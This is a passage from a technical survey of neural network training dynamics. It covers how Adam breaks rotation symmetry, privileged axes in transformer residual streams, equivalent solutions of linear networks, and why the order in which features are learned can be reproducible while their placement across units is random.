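Adam commutes with reorderings and sign flips but with no other rotation or reflection. Suppose the gradients for the weights from one input to two hidden units are 1 and 0. Adam's first step divides each gradient by its own size, so it subtracts α(1, 0). If we rotate the hidden layer with network B's matrix, the gradients become 0.6 and −0.8, and Adam subtracts α(1, −1). If Adam commuted with this rotation, it would subtract α(0.6, −0.8).

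Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, measured the effect with a rotated version of the twin run. Small transformers with two layers of four heads learned addition modulo 47. Each rotated twin started with the same function as the original, but with the query and key matrices of every head rotated. For comparison, Singh also trained unrotated twins whose starting weights differed from the original's by a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷. After one step of Adam, the rotated twins' outputs already differed by four orders of magnitude more than those of the perturbed twins. By the end of training, the query-key products of the rotated twins were 56% apart. With plain gradient descent, or with a version of Adam that uses one common scale for all weights, rotated twins stayed as close as perturbed ones. With Muon, both the rotated and the perturbed twins drifted apart later,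 which suggests that rounding errors were the cause.

Rotating the starting weights can therefore change what the network learns under Adam. A learning curve still doesn't reveal the index, but it could indicate whether features line up with axes, since a run from a rotated start no longer has the same curve.

The difference doesn't always affect the quality of the result. When Singh trained small add-on matrices for a frozen model, Adam runs that started from rotated copies of the same matrices diverged at the first update, but their losses on new data ended up close. The choice of solution matters more in other problems. In recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from incomplete measurements, Adam had a relative error of 0.57, compared with 0.20 for the version with one common scale. A third version, which restored the rotation symmetry but kept different scales for different rows, had an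 error of 0.46. By that comparison, breaking the symmetry accounts for only about 30% of Adam's disadvantage.

It is less clear whether Adam benefits from the usual axes. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues found that Adam trains transformers worse after a random rotation of the parameter space (*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, 2024). *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports no loss of performance when Adam runs in rotated coordinates. The two results may be compatible, because Maes and colleagues also found structured rotations that did no harm or even helped. The effect presumably depends on which weights the rotation mixes.

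### Privileged axes in the residual stream

If the residual stream has no preferred axes, a large feature should spread over many coordinates. But Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of large transformers hold values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates held such outliers.

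The main test uses kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, which is 3 for a normal distribution. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space are roughly normally distributed, so if every feature pointed in a random direction, the coordinates of an activation vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. In the trained model, the kurtosis was far higher, but randomly rotating the same activations brought it to almost exactly 3. This shows that the extreme values depended on the model's original axes.

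The researchers then tested possible causes of the extreme values. Replacing LayerNorm with a normalisation that treats all directions alike didn't remove them. Rotating all the weights of the finished model barely changed its loss, which ruled out limited numerical precision as an influence on the finished model's outputs. The researchers also trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and their stream had a kurtosis of about 3. When all layers shared the same rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their own computations. The network evidently didn't need the preferred axes, so the researchers suspected Adam.

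Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested that suspicion. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This settles the cause for one small model, but how Adam produces the extreme values remains open.

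High kurtosis in one run does not show that another run has similar axes. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) looked for agreement between the axes of 12 language models, using 627 sentences. They matched each residual coordinate of one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation again on held-out sentences. They repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one model's coordinates.

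The average correlation between Pythia-160M and the other models was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop was small but occurred for every pair of models. Two copies of Pythia-160M from different seeds had a correlation of 0.30, which fell by about as much as it did for the other pairs. A rotation chosen to maximise the match aligned the models far better than the original axes did, so most of what the models share lies in directions that do not line up with single coordinates.

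The gap also grows during training. At the start it averaged 0.003 across pairs of seeds in five model sizes, which is not clearly different from zero. By the end it averaged 0.014, and most of the increase came after about step 30,000. In the runs of van der Wal and colleagues, agreement on multiple-choice questions had levelled off by around step 10,000, so the axes seem to keep converging after the predictions have stopped. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam plays a part. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few feed-forward neurons, it may respond most strongly to the same inputs as those neurons, and such neurons can be similar across runs. They did not test this explanation.

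The procedure accepts the best match at any index and with either sign. A coordinate with the same role could therefore appear in every run but at a random index, as the symmetry argument predicts for training with Adam.

The evidence from image networks is mixed. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that networks from different seeds match better along their own axes than along rotated ones, and that the match worsens gradually as the rotation grows. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* found that, except in the narrowest networks, units matched less well between two trained networks than between two untrained ones. Both findings can be true because they use different baselines. Training can make single units less alike across runs and still leave them more alike than random mixtures of units.

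### Equal functions, different representations

A rotation changes the hidden coordinates, but not the dot products between the hidden activations of different inputs. If H has one column of hidden values per input, then (QH)ᵀ(QH) = HᵀH for any rotation Q. Two runs that differ only by a rotation therefore have the same similarity matrix, HᵀH.

Two networks with the same function can differ by more than a rotation. Network C also computes y = 5x₁ + 10x₂, with rounded weights:

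- h₁ = 1.50x₁ + 2.99x₂
- h₂ = 0
- y = 3.34h₁

The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1) both give the output 10. Their hidden activations are perpendicular in networks A and B but identical in network C. No rotation turns perpendicular vectors into identical ones, so networks with the same outputs can have representations that differ by more than a rotation.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes all the two-layer linear networks ŷ = W₂W₁x that minimise the mean squared error, given a hidden layer at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. These are the networks for which W₂W₁Σ_xx = Σ_yx, where Σ_xx is the average of xxᵀ over the training examples and Σ_yx is the average of yxᵀ.

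Their analysis divides the input space into three parts. Relevant directions affect the correct output. Irrelevant directions occur in the data but don't affect it, like (2, −1) in the example, which gives 5 × 2 − 10 = 0. Unobserved directions never occur in the data. An optimal network can have any first-layer weights for irrelevant and unobserved directions, as long as the second layer cancels any effect on the training outputs. Network A keeps the irrelevant direction in its hidden layer, whereas network C discards it.

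Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution by what they minimise among the optimal networks. Here X is the matrix of training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Type of solution | What it minimises | Similarity matrix on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing further | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | The same for all such solutions |
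| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | The same for all such solutions |

Least-squares solutions give no output for unobserved directions. This restricts the function outside the training data but leaves the hidden activations on that data as free as before. Minimum-norm solutions are much more constrained.

To see why small weights fix the similarities, write the least-squares map as USVᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular and have length 1, and S is a diagonal matrix of strengths. The network has to split each strength s between its two layers, as a product ab = s. Since a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2s, the squared weights are smallest when both layers contribute √s. All minimum-weight-norm solutions therefore have the form

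- W₁ = R√S Vᵀ
- W₂ = U√S Rᵀ

where R can be any matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The similarity matrix is XᵀV√S RᵀR√S VᵀX. Because RᵀR = I, this simplifies to XᵀVSVᵀX, which depends only on the data. The free choice of R rotates or reflects the hidden activations and does nothing else. In a general solution, an almost arbitrary matrix Q takes the place of R, so QᵀQ stays in the formula, and the irrelevant directions add further free terms.

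Network C is a minimum-weight-norm solution. Its squared weights sum to about 22.4, against 127 in networks A and B.

In one task, a network learns where 16 items, such as a pea, belong in a hierarchy of categories. Braun and colleagues found an optimal network for this task in which the hidden activations of the items form the outline of an elephant, which shows how arbitrary the general solutions can be. In the minimum-representation-norm solutions, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar activations. In the minimum-weight-norm solutions, the similarities reflect both the hierarchy and the inputs. The similarity matrices of these two types agree when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but in general they differ, even though the networks compute the same function.

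### Which solutions tolerate noise

Networks A, B and C perform equally well on any new data because performance depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for all three. Noise in the inputs also affects them equally. If the noise has variance σ² in each coordinate, it adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected loss. All least-squares solutions minimise the resulting sum, including those with nearly arbitrary hidden activations.

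Noise in the weights, by contrast, has a larger effect when the hidden activations W₁x or the outgoing weights W₂ are large, because errors in W₂ are multiplied by W₁x and errors in W₁ are multiplied by W₂. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c)/2P, where P is the number of training examples and c is the same for every solution. Only the minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise this loss. Networks that are as robust as possible to small weight changes must therefore share one similarity matrix, which the task and the training inputs determine.

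These theorems cover all optimal networks, including those that training would never reach. Ordinary training may well tend toward the constrained ones. A penalty on squared weights favors a small weight norm, and Ziyin (2024) proves in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* that a strong enough penalty combined with rotation symmetry leads to low-rank solutions. If two runs compute the same function and both have nearly minimal weight norm, we can expect their hidden layers to match up to a rotation, at least in linear networks. We can't expect this from equal outputs alone, without evidence about the norms.

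### Similar representations without the same function

The reverse inference also fails, because networks with identical hidden layers can have different output weights. Braun and colleagues also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The accuracy of these predictions depended more on the types of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. Among networks with different functions, predictions made from a least-squares solution were the most accurate.

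The toy networks show why. Network A's hidden layer keeps both inputs, so a linear map can reconstruct from it the hidden layer of any linear network with the same inputs, whatever that network computes. Network C's hidden layer keeps only one combination of the inputs, so a linear map can't reconstruct network A's hidden layer from it, even though the two networks compute the same function.

### A ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units

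ReLU networks allow fewer exact changes than linear ones, but their hidden layers are also flexible. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units, starting from small weights, on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The similarities between its hidden activations came to reflect the digit classes. The researchers then used a separate optimisation to reshape the activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every image in the training set to the same class as before.

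Ordinary training is unlikely to produce elephants. The experiment shows only that very different hidden activations can give the same class predictions. It also preserves less than the linear examples do, because the scores can change as long as the same class still scores highest.

In a stricter test, Braun and colleagues made changes that preserve the network's function exactly on the data:

- They rescaled the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit.
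- They added units with random incoming weights and no effect on the output.
- They duplicated units and halved the outgoing weights of both copies.
- They changed the incoming weights only in directions that the training images never use.

Even such exact changes can produce a similarity matrix that no longer reflects the digit classes. They also affected robustness much as the linear theory predicts. In networks trained from eight random starts, the first three changes made test accuracy fall faster under noise in the weights. Of these, duplication did the least damage, because the noise in the two copies partly averages out. The fourth change did not affect robustness to weight noise, but it was the only one that made the networks more sensitive to noise in the images.

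## How the order can be fixed while the placement is random

Symmetry makes a feature's index random, but it doesn't explain why separate runs would learn features in the same order. The clearest explanation comes from linear networks with one hidden layer, whose training has an exact solution. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived this solution in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for the network ŷ = W₂W₁x, trained by gradient descent on the squared error. They assumed steps so small that the weights follow a smooth path, whitened inputs (uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, so Σ_xx = I), and small starting weights of a special form.

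### Stronger modes first

With whitened inputs, everything this network can learn is in the input–output matrix Σ_yx from the previous section, which we can factor as USVᵀ. Each column of V is an input direction, and the matching column of U is an output direction. Together they form a mode, and the corresponding number s on the diagonal of S measures how strongly the data link the two directions.

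*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) describes a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode separates animals from plants, another separates the bird from the fish, and another separates the flower from the tree. The animal–plant mode is stronger than the finer ones because it accounts for more of the data, and none of these strengths depends on random numbers.

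The special starting weights are

- W₁ = R√A Vᵀ
- W₂ = U√A Rᵀ

The diagonal matrix A holds the strength u that the network currently gives each mode. R is any matrix with RᵀR = I, and each of its columns lists how much of one mode each hidden unit carries. The network's function is then W₂W₁ = U√A RᵀR√A Vᵀ = UAVᵀ. Gradient descent changes the incoming weights at the rate

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ_yx − W₂W₁) = R√A(S − A)Vᵀ,

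where τ is a unit of time that depends on the step size. The right-hand side has the same R and V as W₁ itself, so only √A changes. For each mode this means τ d√u/dt = √u(s − u), and therefore

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

A mode grows very slowly while u is near zero, because each layer's gradient is proportional to the weights of the other layer. Growth is fastest at u = s/2 and stops at u = s. Solving the equation from a starting value u₀ shows that a mode is half learned at

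t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

With an initial strength of u₀ = 0.001, a mode of final strength 3 reaches half that strength at about 1.33τ, and a mode of final strength 1 does so at about 3.45τ. The loss here is half the squared error, excluding the part that no linear network can remove.

| Time | Mode with s = 3 | Mode with s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 1.00τ | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
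| 1.33τ | 1.50 | 0.014 | 1.61 |
| 2.00τ | 2.95 | 0.052 | 0.45 |
| 3.45τ | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 5.00τ | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

At 2τ the network has learned 98% of the strong mode and 5% of the weak one. This order is hard to reverse. The strong mode would reach its halfway point as late as the weak one only if its starting value were more than 300,000 times smaller, about 3 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 0.001.

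In this linear model, the hidden layer is the source of both the fixed learning order and the freedom in where features are placed. Without a hidden layer, a mode of final strength s grows from zero as s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), as Saxe and colleagues show in their 2018 paper. All modes therefore reach half their final strength at the same time, 0.69τ, however strong they are.

### One loss curve for every R

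R cancelled when we multiplied the two layers, so it affects neither the output nor the loss at any time. It also cancels in the similarity matrix of the hidden activations, which equals XᵀVAVᵀX throughout training. We saw the same cancellation in the previous section, in the minimum-weight-norm solutions of Braun and colleagues, but only for networks that had finished training.

To see what R does affect, take the task y₁ = 3x₁ and y₂ = x₂, for which U and V are both the identity. At the end of training, three choices of R give these hidden units:

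| R | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Location of the strong mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.73x₁ | x₂ | Unit 1 |
| Swap | x₂ | 1.73x₁ | Unit 2 |
| Rotation by 45° | 1.22x₁ − 0.71x₂ | 1.22x₁ + 0.71x₂ | Half in each unit |

All three runs follow the loss values in the earlier table and learn 3x₁ before x₂, but switching off unit 1 has a different effect in each. When R is the identity, the network loses its first output and keeps the second. The swapped network does the opposite. The rotated network keeps a distorted version of both outputs, with y₁ = 1.5x₁ + 0.87x₂ and y₂ = 0.87x₁ + 0.5x₂.

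Under Adam, the first two runs would still share a loss curve, but the rotated one would in general depart from it.

The special starting weights are not essential for R to drop out. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, collect W₁ᵀW₁, W₂W₁ and W₂W₂ᵀ into one large matrix M. None of these products changes if we rotate the hidden layer. M obeys

τ dM/dt = FM + MF − M²,

where F contains only Σ_yx and a number λ that measures how unequal the two layers are at the start. Knowing M at the start is therefore enough to predict the function and the hidden similarities at every later time, without knowing what any single unit does. The equation assumes whitened inputs and starting weights with W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI, which wide networks with a standard random start approximately satisfy.

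### How a random start chooses R

In an ordinary run, the random initial weights determine R. For one mode, let a be the vector of weights from its input direction to the hidden units, and b the vector of weights from the hidden units to its output direction. While all weights are small, τ da/dt = sb and τ db/dt = sa, so a + b grows as e^(st/τ) while a − b shrinks. Both vectors therefore turn toward the direction of a(0) + b(0), which becomes the mode's column of R, apart from corrections that keep different modes perpendicular.

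If the starting weights are independent Gaussians, a(0) + b(0) is equally likely to point in any direction, so the placement is random. Its length matters too, because it fixes the effective starting strength u₀. But in a wide layer this length hardly differs between runs. With 100 hidden units, u₀ varies by about 14%, which moves the halfway point of the mode with s = 1 by only 0.07τ. The gap between the two modes in the table is 2.12τ. (If the strengths were 1.02 and 1, the gap would be about 0.06τ and the order would often switch.)

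In 2013, Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulations of networks that started with small random weights. The networks learned 32 items, each with 1,000 properties that followed a branching hierarchy. The predicted curves reasonably approximated the results for linear networks and for a network with tanh units, though the researchers warn that the agreement with tanh probably depends on the task.

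Their 2018 paper compares the hidden layers of networks from such runs. Two networks that started with small random weights ended up with different responses in their individual hidden units but nearly identical similarity matrices. Two networks that started with large random weights learned the same function but had different similarity matrices. Small starting weights therefore make the hidden layers agree up to a rotation.

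### Which unit takes which feature

In a linear network with small starting weights, a mode usually stays spread over many units. In a nonlinear network, a single unit can learn a whole feature, so it makes more sense to ask which unit learns it. Theorists study this with a teacher–student setup, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed network (the teacher). Each unit of the teacher is a feature, so the features are known in advance.

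In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) work out when a student network learns each feature of a teacher network and which of its units learns it. The theory covers networks with one hidden layer, trained on Gaussian inputs with a fresh example at every step. The teacher's features point in perpendicular directions, and each has a strength *a*. The student starts with very small weights, and the size of each unit's incoming weights sets its outgoing weight.

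Let z be the squared overlap between a student unit and a teacher feature, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for a perfect match. Early in training, for one particular activation function (the fourth Hermite polynomial),

dz/dt ≈ 8az², so z(t) = 1/(1/z₀ − 8at).

The overlap stays near its starting value z₀ for most of the time, then rises sharply around t = 1/(8az₀), so the student learns the pair with the largest product az₀ first. Once the student has learned that feature, the feature no longer contributes to the error, and the remaining units respond to the error that is left. To predict the whole assignment, one picks the pair with the largest product, crosses out its unit and feature, and repeats with the rest. Ren and colleagues call this greedy maximum selection.

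Suppose the teacher has a feature A of strength 0.96 and a feature B of strength 0.28, and the student has three units:

| Student unit | z₀ with A | z₀ with B | az₀ for A | az₀ for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.00096 | 0.00112 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.00288 | 0.00056 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.00192 | 0.00028 |

The largest product is 0.00288, so unit 2 learns A at about t = 43. Unit 1 has the largest remaining product for B and learns it at about t = 112, and unit 3 stays unused. Swapping the starting weights of units 1 and 2 makes unit 1 learn A and unit 2 learn B, at the same two times.

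Random initialization affects the order more here than in the linear network. Halving a mode's starting strength in the linear network delays it by only 0.35τ/s, because the learning time depends on the logarithm of u₀. Here, halving z₀ doubles the learning time, as does halving the teacher's strength a. In the example, B would come first if its best starting overlap were more than 3.4 times that of A. A larger student makes the order more reproducible, because the best of many random overlaps has less relative variation than a single one, but this variation shrinks slowly as the student grows.

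Ren and colleagues also consider a teacher whose pth feature has strength proportional to p^(−β). The student learns that feature at a time proportional to p^β, up to logarithmic factors. With β = 0.8, the 100th feature takes about 6.3 times as long to learn as the 10th, but the 11th takes only 8% longer than the 10th, so neighbours will often swap places in the order. When there are many features, the total loss falls smoothly even though the student learns each one abruptly, so a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out a fixed order.

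The best and second-best units for a feature can have almost equal starting overlaps. The proof therefore needs a step size small enough that noise from the random examples can't erase the leading unit's advantage. At larger step sizes, the order of the data may well help determine which unit learns the feature.

### Before units have separate roles

A run can pass through a stage in which no assignment exists yet. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies student and teacher networks with k hidden units each, where k grows in proportion to the number of inputs. All the teacher's units have the same outgoing weight, so none is stronger than the others.

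The student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. During this stage it recovers the teacher's weights only up to a rotation, and no student unit resembles any particular teacher unit. Later, a sizeable share of the student units each become strongly correlated with one teacher unit. This takes time of order kʳ/(log k)^(r−2), where r is the lowest degree above 2 in the activation function's Hermite expansion. This degree is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU.

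The activation function and the sizes of the networks fix the order of these stages. Any student unit can come to match any teacher unit, so Zhou and colleagues measure the match by taking the best one over all reorderings of the units. Their equations assume that the summary quantities follow the same path in every run. Mathematicians have proved this for networks with few hidden units, but for very wide networks the theory assumes a reproducible learning curve without testing it.

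The transition is easier to picture in narrow networks. In a classic analysis by Saad and Solla, described by Zhou and colleagues, the loss stalls at a point where every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit. This point is unstable, so tiny initial differences grow exponentially until each student unit matches a different teacher unit. This one-to-one matching is not guaranteed when the student has spare units. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) contrasts students that use only some of their units with students that spread the same teacher features redundantly across many.

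### Attention heads that start out alike

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, observed a similar process in small transformers. Each token in their artificial text depended on the previous 12 tokens, divided into three groups of four positions. The groups influenced the next token by different amounts, and the transformer had three attention heads, enough for one per group.

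At step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. The data determines the ranking of the groups, but which head moves away depends on small initial differences between the heads.

Removing either condition changes the outcome. When the researchers started a simplified version of the model with identical heads, it learned only the most influential pattern. When they gave all groups equal influence, the model still learned one pattern first, but which one depended on the random start. It then learned the other two together.

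Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe such processes as a race among dormant units, whose weights are still close to zero. In one of their examples, a transformer with linear attention learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. Its heads learn the principal components of the inputs one at a time, in order of decreasing variance. The wait for the next component is at least proportional to 1/(λ²μ), where λ is the variance of the inputs along that component and μ is the size of the largest dormant head. The data fix λ, while μ depends on the initial weights, and neither depends on which head is the largest.

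### The general argument

These examples suggest splitting the random start into two parts. The first part consists of quantities that don't change when we reorder the units, or rotate them where rotation is a symmetry. These include the starting strength u₀ of a mode and the largest overlap that any student unit has with feature A. The second part is the labelling, meaning which unit has that overlap or which direction the mode points in.

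When applying the symmetry before training gives the same result as applying it afterwards, the labelling affects only where features are placed. When the network learns each ability depends on the data and on the part of the initialization that the symmetry leaves unchanged. The order is therefore reproducible if the data separate the learning times by more than the variation due to that part of the initialization.

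If two abilities are interchangeable in the data, there is no such gap, and their order cannot be fixed. For each random start from which the network learns one ability first, swapping the two abilities gives an equally likely start from which it learns the other first. This is presumably why transformers learned 16 equally difficult output bits in varying orders.

Kunin and colleagues also analyse a network in which unit i receives only input i, so its units can't be interchanged. When the starting weights are vanishingly small, the data determine both the order and the placement. Removing the symmetry between units thus removes the random placement, as expected from the argument.

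### What happens when the strengths are equal

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) compare two kinds of network whose loss falls in steps separated by long plateaus. In linear networks, the plateaus come from differences in strength between modes, while in linear attention they come from differences between the heads' starting weights.

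This happens because small weights in linear attention grow at a rate roughly proportional to their square, so one head at a time becomes large. If a weight v grew at a rate proportional to v, two units that start at 0.010 and 0.009 would keep the same ratio. If the growth rate is v², then v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). The unit that started at 0.010 reaches 1 at t = 99, when the other has reached only 0.083, so an 11% lead has become a twelvefold one.

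Zhang and colleagues then made all the strengths equal. The linear network now learned all the modes together, so only the plateau at the start remained. With linear attention, the plateaus became shorter but did not disappear. Adding units barely changed the linear network's curve, but it shortened the plateaus of linear attention because the largest starting values lie closer together with more units.

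A staircase in the loss curve does not by itself show that the data fix the order. When the components have equal strengths, linear attention still learns in steps, but the data don't determine which component is learned first. Several runs could then have similar loss curves while learning different components at each step. Testing claim 1 therefore requires checking which ability the network learns at each drop in the loss, and whether it is the same one in other runs.

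The theory of stepwise learning mostly covers small networks with small starting weights. Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus and make the steps less distinct, although Zhang and colleagues found that networks with intermediate starting weights still learned roughly from simple to complex. A tanh network with small starting weights behaves like a linear network at first, but it does not necessarily go through clear stages afterwards. Kunin and colleagues' account of the race has been proved to match gradient descent only for the network in which each unit has its own input. Proving stepwise learning throughout training remains an open problem, especially in deeper networks, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025).

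## Measurements of when functions appear and where they sit

The theory in the previous section covers linear networks and small nonlinear ones, mostly trained on artificial data. For larger networks and natural data, we have to measure when functions appear and which units carry them. The earliest studies measured only the order in which functions appear, by comparing the outputs of many networks during training.

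### The order in which networks learn single images

Hacohen and colleagues trained many copies of the same image classifier from different random starts and recorded which images each copy classified correctly. Their main measure is TP-agreement (short for true-positive agreement). For an image x with the correct label y, it is the share of the N networks that get x right after e passes through the training data:

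TPa(x, y) = (number of networks that assign label y to x) / N

Suppose three networks each classify two of three images correctly. If they all get the same two right, the TP-agreements are 1, 1 and 0. If each network misses a different image, all three are 2/3. The average is 2/3 in both cases, so the evidence for a common order is in how the values are distributed. They stay near 0 and 1 throughout training if the networks learn images in the same order, but cluster around the networks' average accuracy if they learn independently.

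Within a few passes through ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, nearly all of 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, got the same small share of images right and the rest wrong. As training went on, images moved from the wrong group to the right one and rarely moved back. When copies got an image wrong, they also tended to give it the same wrong label.

Hacohen and colleagues compared different designs by averaging each image's TP-agreement over all stages of training. This average, called the accessibility score, is high for images that networks learn early. The table shows how strongly the scores correlate between groups of networks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

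| Groups compared | Images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 ResNet-50s and 13 other ResNet-50s | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| 27 ResNet-50s and 6 DenseNets | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| 27 ResNet-50s and 22 AlexNets | ImageNet | 0.87 |
| 100 small VGG networks and 19 VGG-19s | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 |
| 100 small VGG networks and 20 VGG-19s | CIFAR-100 | 0.78 |

The 0.99 figure comes from comparing averages over 13 networks, and averaging cancels much of the variation between individual runs. Two single networks would probably agree less.

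The common order persisted when the researchers changed the optimizer, batch size or activation function. It also appeared in 100 networks that sorted programming questions by language. When the researchers split a set of clothing pictures into 60 parts of 1,000 images, networks trained on different parts still learned the shared test images in a similar order.

The order disappeared in three experiments:

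- The images were striped patches in 12 overlapping classes, which differed in colour and orientation.
- The data were random points from two heavily overlapping Gaussian distributions in 3,072 dimensions.
- The images were ordinary photographs of small mammals, but with randomly shuffled labels.

To measure how sharply the TP-agreements split into two groups, the researchers used kurtosis − skewness² − 1, which is 0 when only two values occur and 2 for a normal distribution. With the correct labels on the mammal photographs, this score stayed at or below 0.22 during learning. With shuffled labels, the networks still memorised every training image, but the score never fell below 1.07 on the training images or 1.35 on the test images. Presumably shuffling removed most of the differences in difficulty that had separated the learning times, so the random start had more influence on the order.

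The order depends on the learning method as well as the data. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, adding them one at a time, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of the neural networks. Linear neural networks shared an order even more clearly than nonlinear ones, with a score of at most 0.06 on the mammals. This fits the solvable linear model, in which the data and gradient descent together determine the order.

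### A common path through prediction space

TP-agreement records only whether an answer is right. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared all the probabilities a network assigns to the possible answers. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, optimizer, learning rate, batch size, weight penalty, image augmentation and seed. They recorded predictions at about 70 points in each run, which gave 151,407 sets in total.

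Each set is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions, because there are 50,000 training images with nine free probabilities each. The distance between two networks with probabilities p and q is

d = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c)),

where n runs over the N images and c over the classes. Identical predictions have distance 0. For one image and two classes, a network that answers 0.9 and 0.1 is at a distance of 0.11 from one that answers 0.5 and 0.5.

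The researchers then looked for a low-dimensional map that preserved these distances. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure, by a measure similar to explained variance, and 50 dimensions captured 98%. For predictions on test images, the figures were 63% and 95%.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because nearly all networks start close to uniform guessing and end close to the correct labels, and the first dimension of the map mainly tracks the distance to those labels. But the networks could have taken many routes between the two. The most direct route would improve the predictions for all images at the same rate. The networks deviated from it in similar ways, perhaps because they learn easy images first.

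To compare the shapes of the paths separately from their speed, Mao and colleagues matched checkpoints by progress, a number that goes from 0 at uniform guessing to 1 at the correct labels. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimizer and batch size. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of a similar design, but faster. Networks that differed only in their initial weights followed very similar paths at the same rate. Networks first trained on random labels started elsewhere but soon joined the common path.

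*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses linear networks to argue that this low dimension comes from the task, not from the networks' limited flexibility. In the solvable model too, if a few modes are much stronger than the rest, every run first moves along those few directions, whichever hidden units carry them.

A newer study of language models suggests another reason for a shared order. Liu and colleagues, whose comparison of 45 model pairs was described earlier, found that models usually learn composite tasks after the simpler tasks they combine. They also predicted the learning curves of composite tasks they had set aside, with an R² between 0.68 and 0.84 (1 would be a perfect prediction). If one ability requires another, their order shouldn't depend much on the seed, but the study compares different models rather than seeds, so it doesn't test this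 directly.

### Time and place in the same runs

None of these measurements involves particular units. Trott tested both claims in the same networks, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of the Pythia language models (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads suit a comparison because the previous token helps predict the next one and even small models can learn to attend to it.

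If A(i, j) is the share of attention that a head directs from token i to token j, its score on a sentence of n tokens is

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n.

A head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1. Trott averaged each head's score over the sentences of ten English stories at 16 checkpoints per run, and plotted the highest average at each checkpoint.

The curves of different seeds nearly coincide. They correlate at about 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between model sizes. The highest score begins to climb around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single smooth curve fitted to all the runs explains 95% of the variation and puts the onset between steps 512 and 2,000. In larger models the rise starts slightly earlier, is steeper and reaches a higher peak. The choice of story makes little difference.

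The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely these curves can show timing. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints are at or before step 1,000, and the other four cover the rest of training up to step 143,000. If one curve jumped from a low level to a high one between steps 512 and 1,000, and another did so one checkpoint later, their correlation over the 16 checkpoints would be about 0.86. The observed 0.99 is evidence against large differences in timing, but two seeds whose heads formed at steps 600 and 900 could look the same.

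The curves plot the highest score across all heads in all layers, and that value is the same whichever head it comes from. The curves therefore can't show which head performs the function or which layer it is in. Different heads can have the highest score at different checkpoints of the same run.

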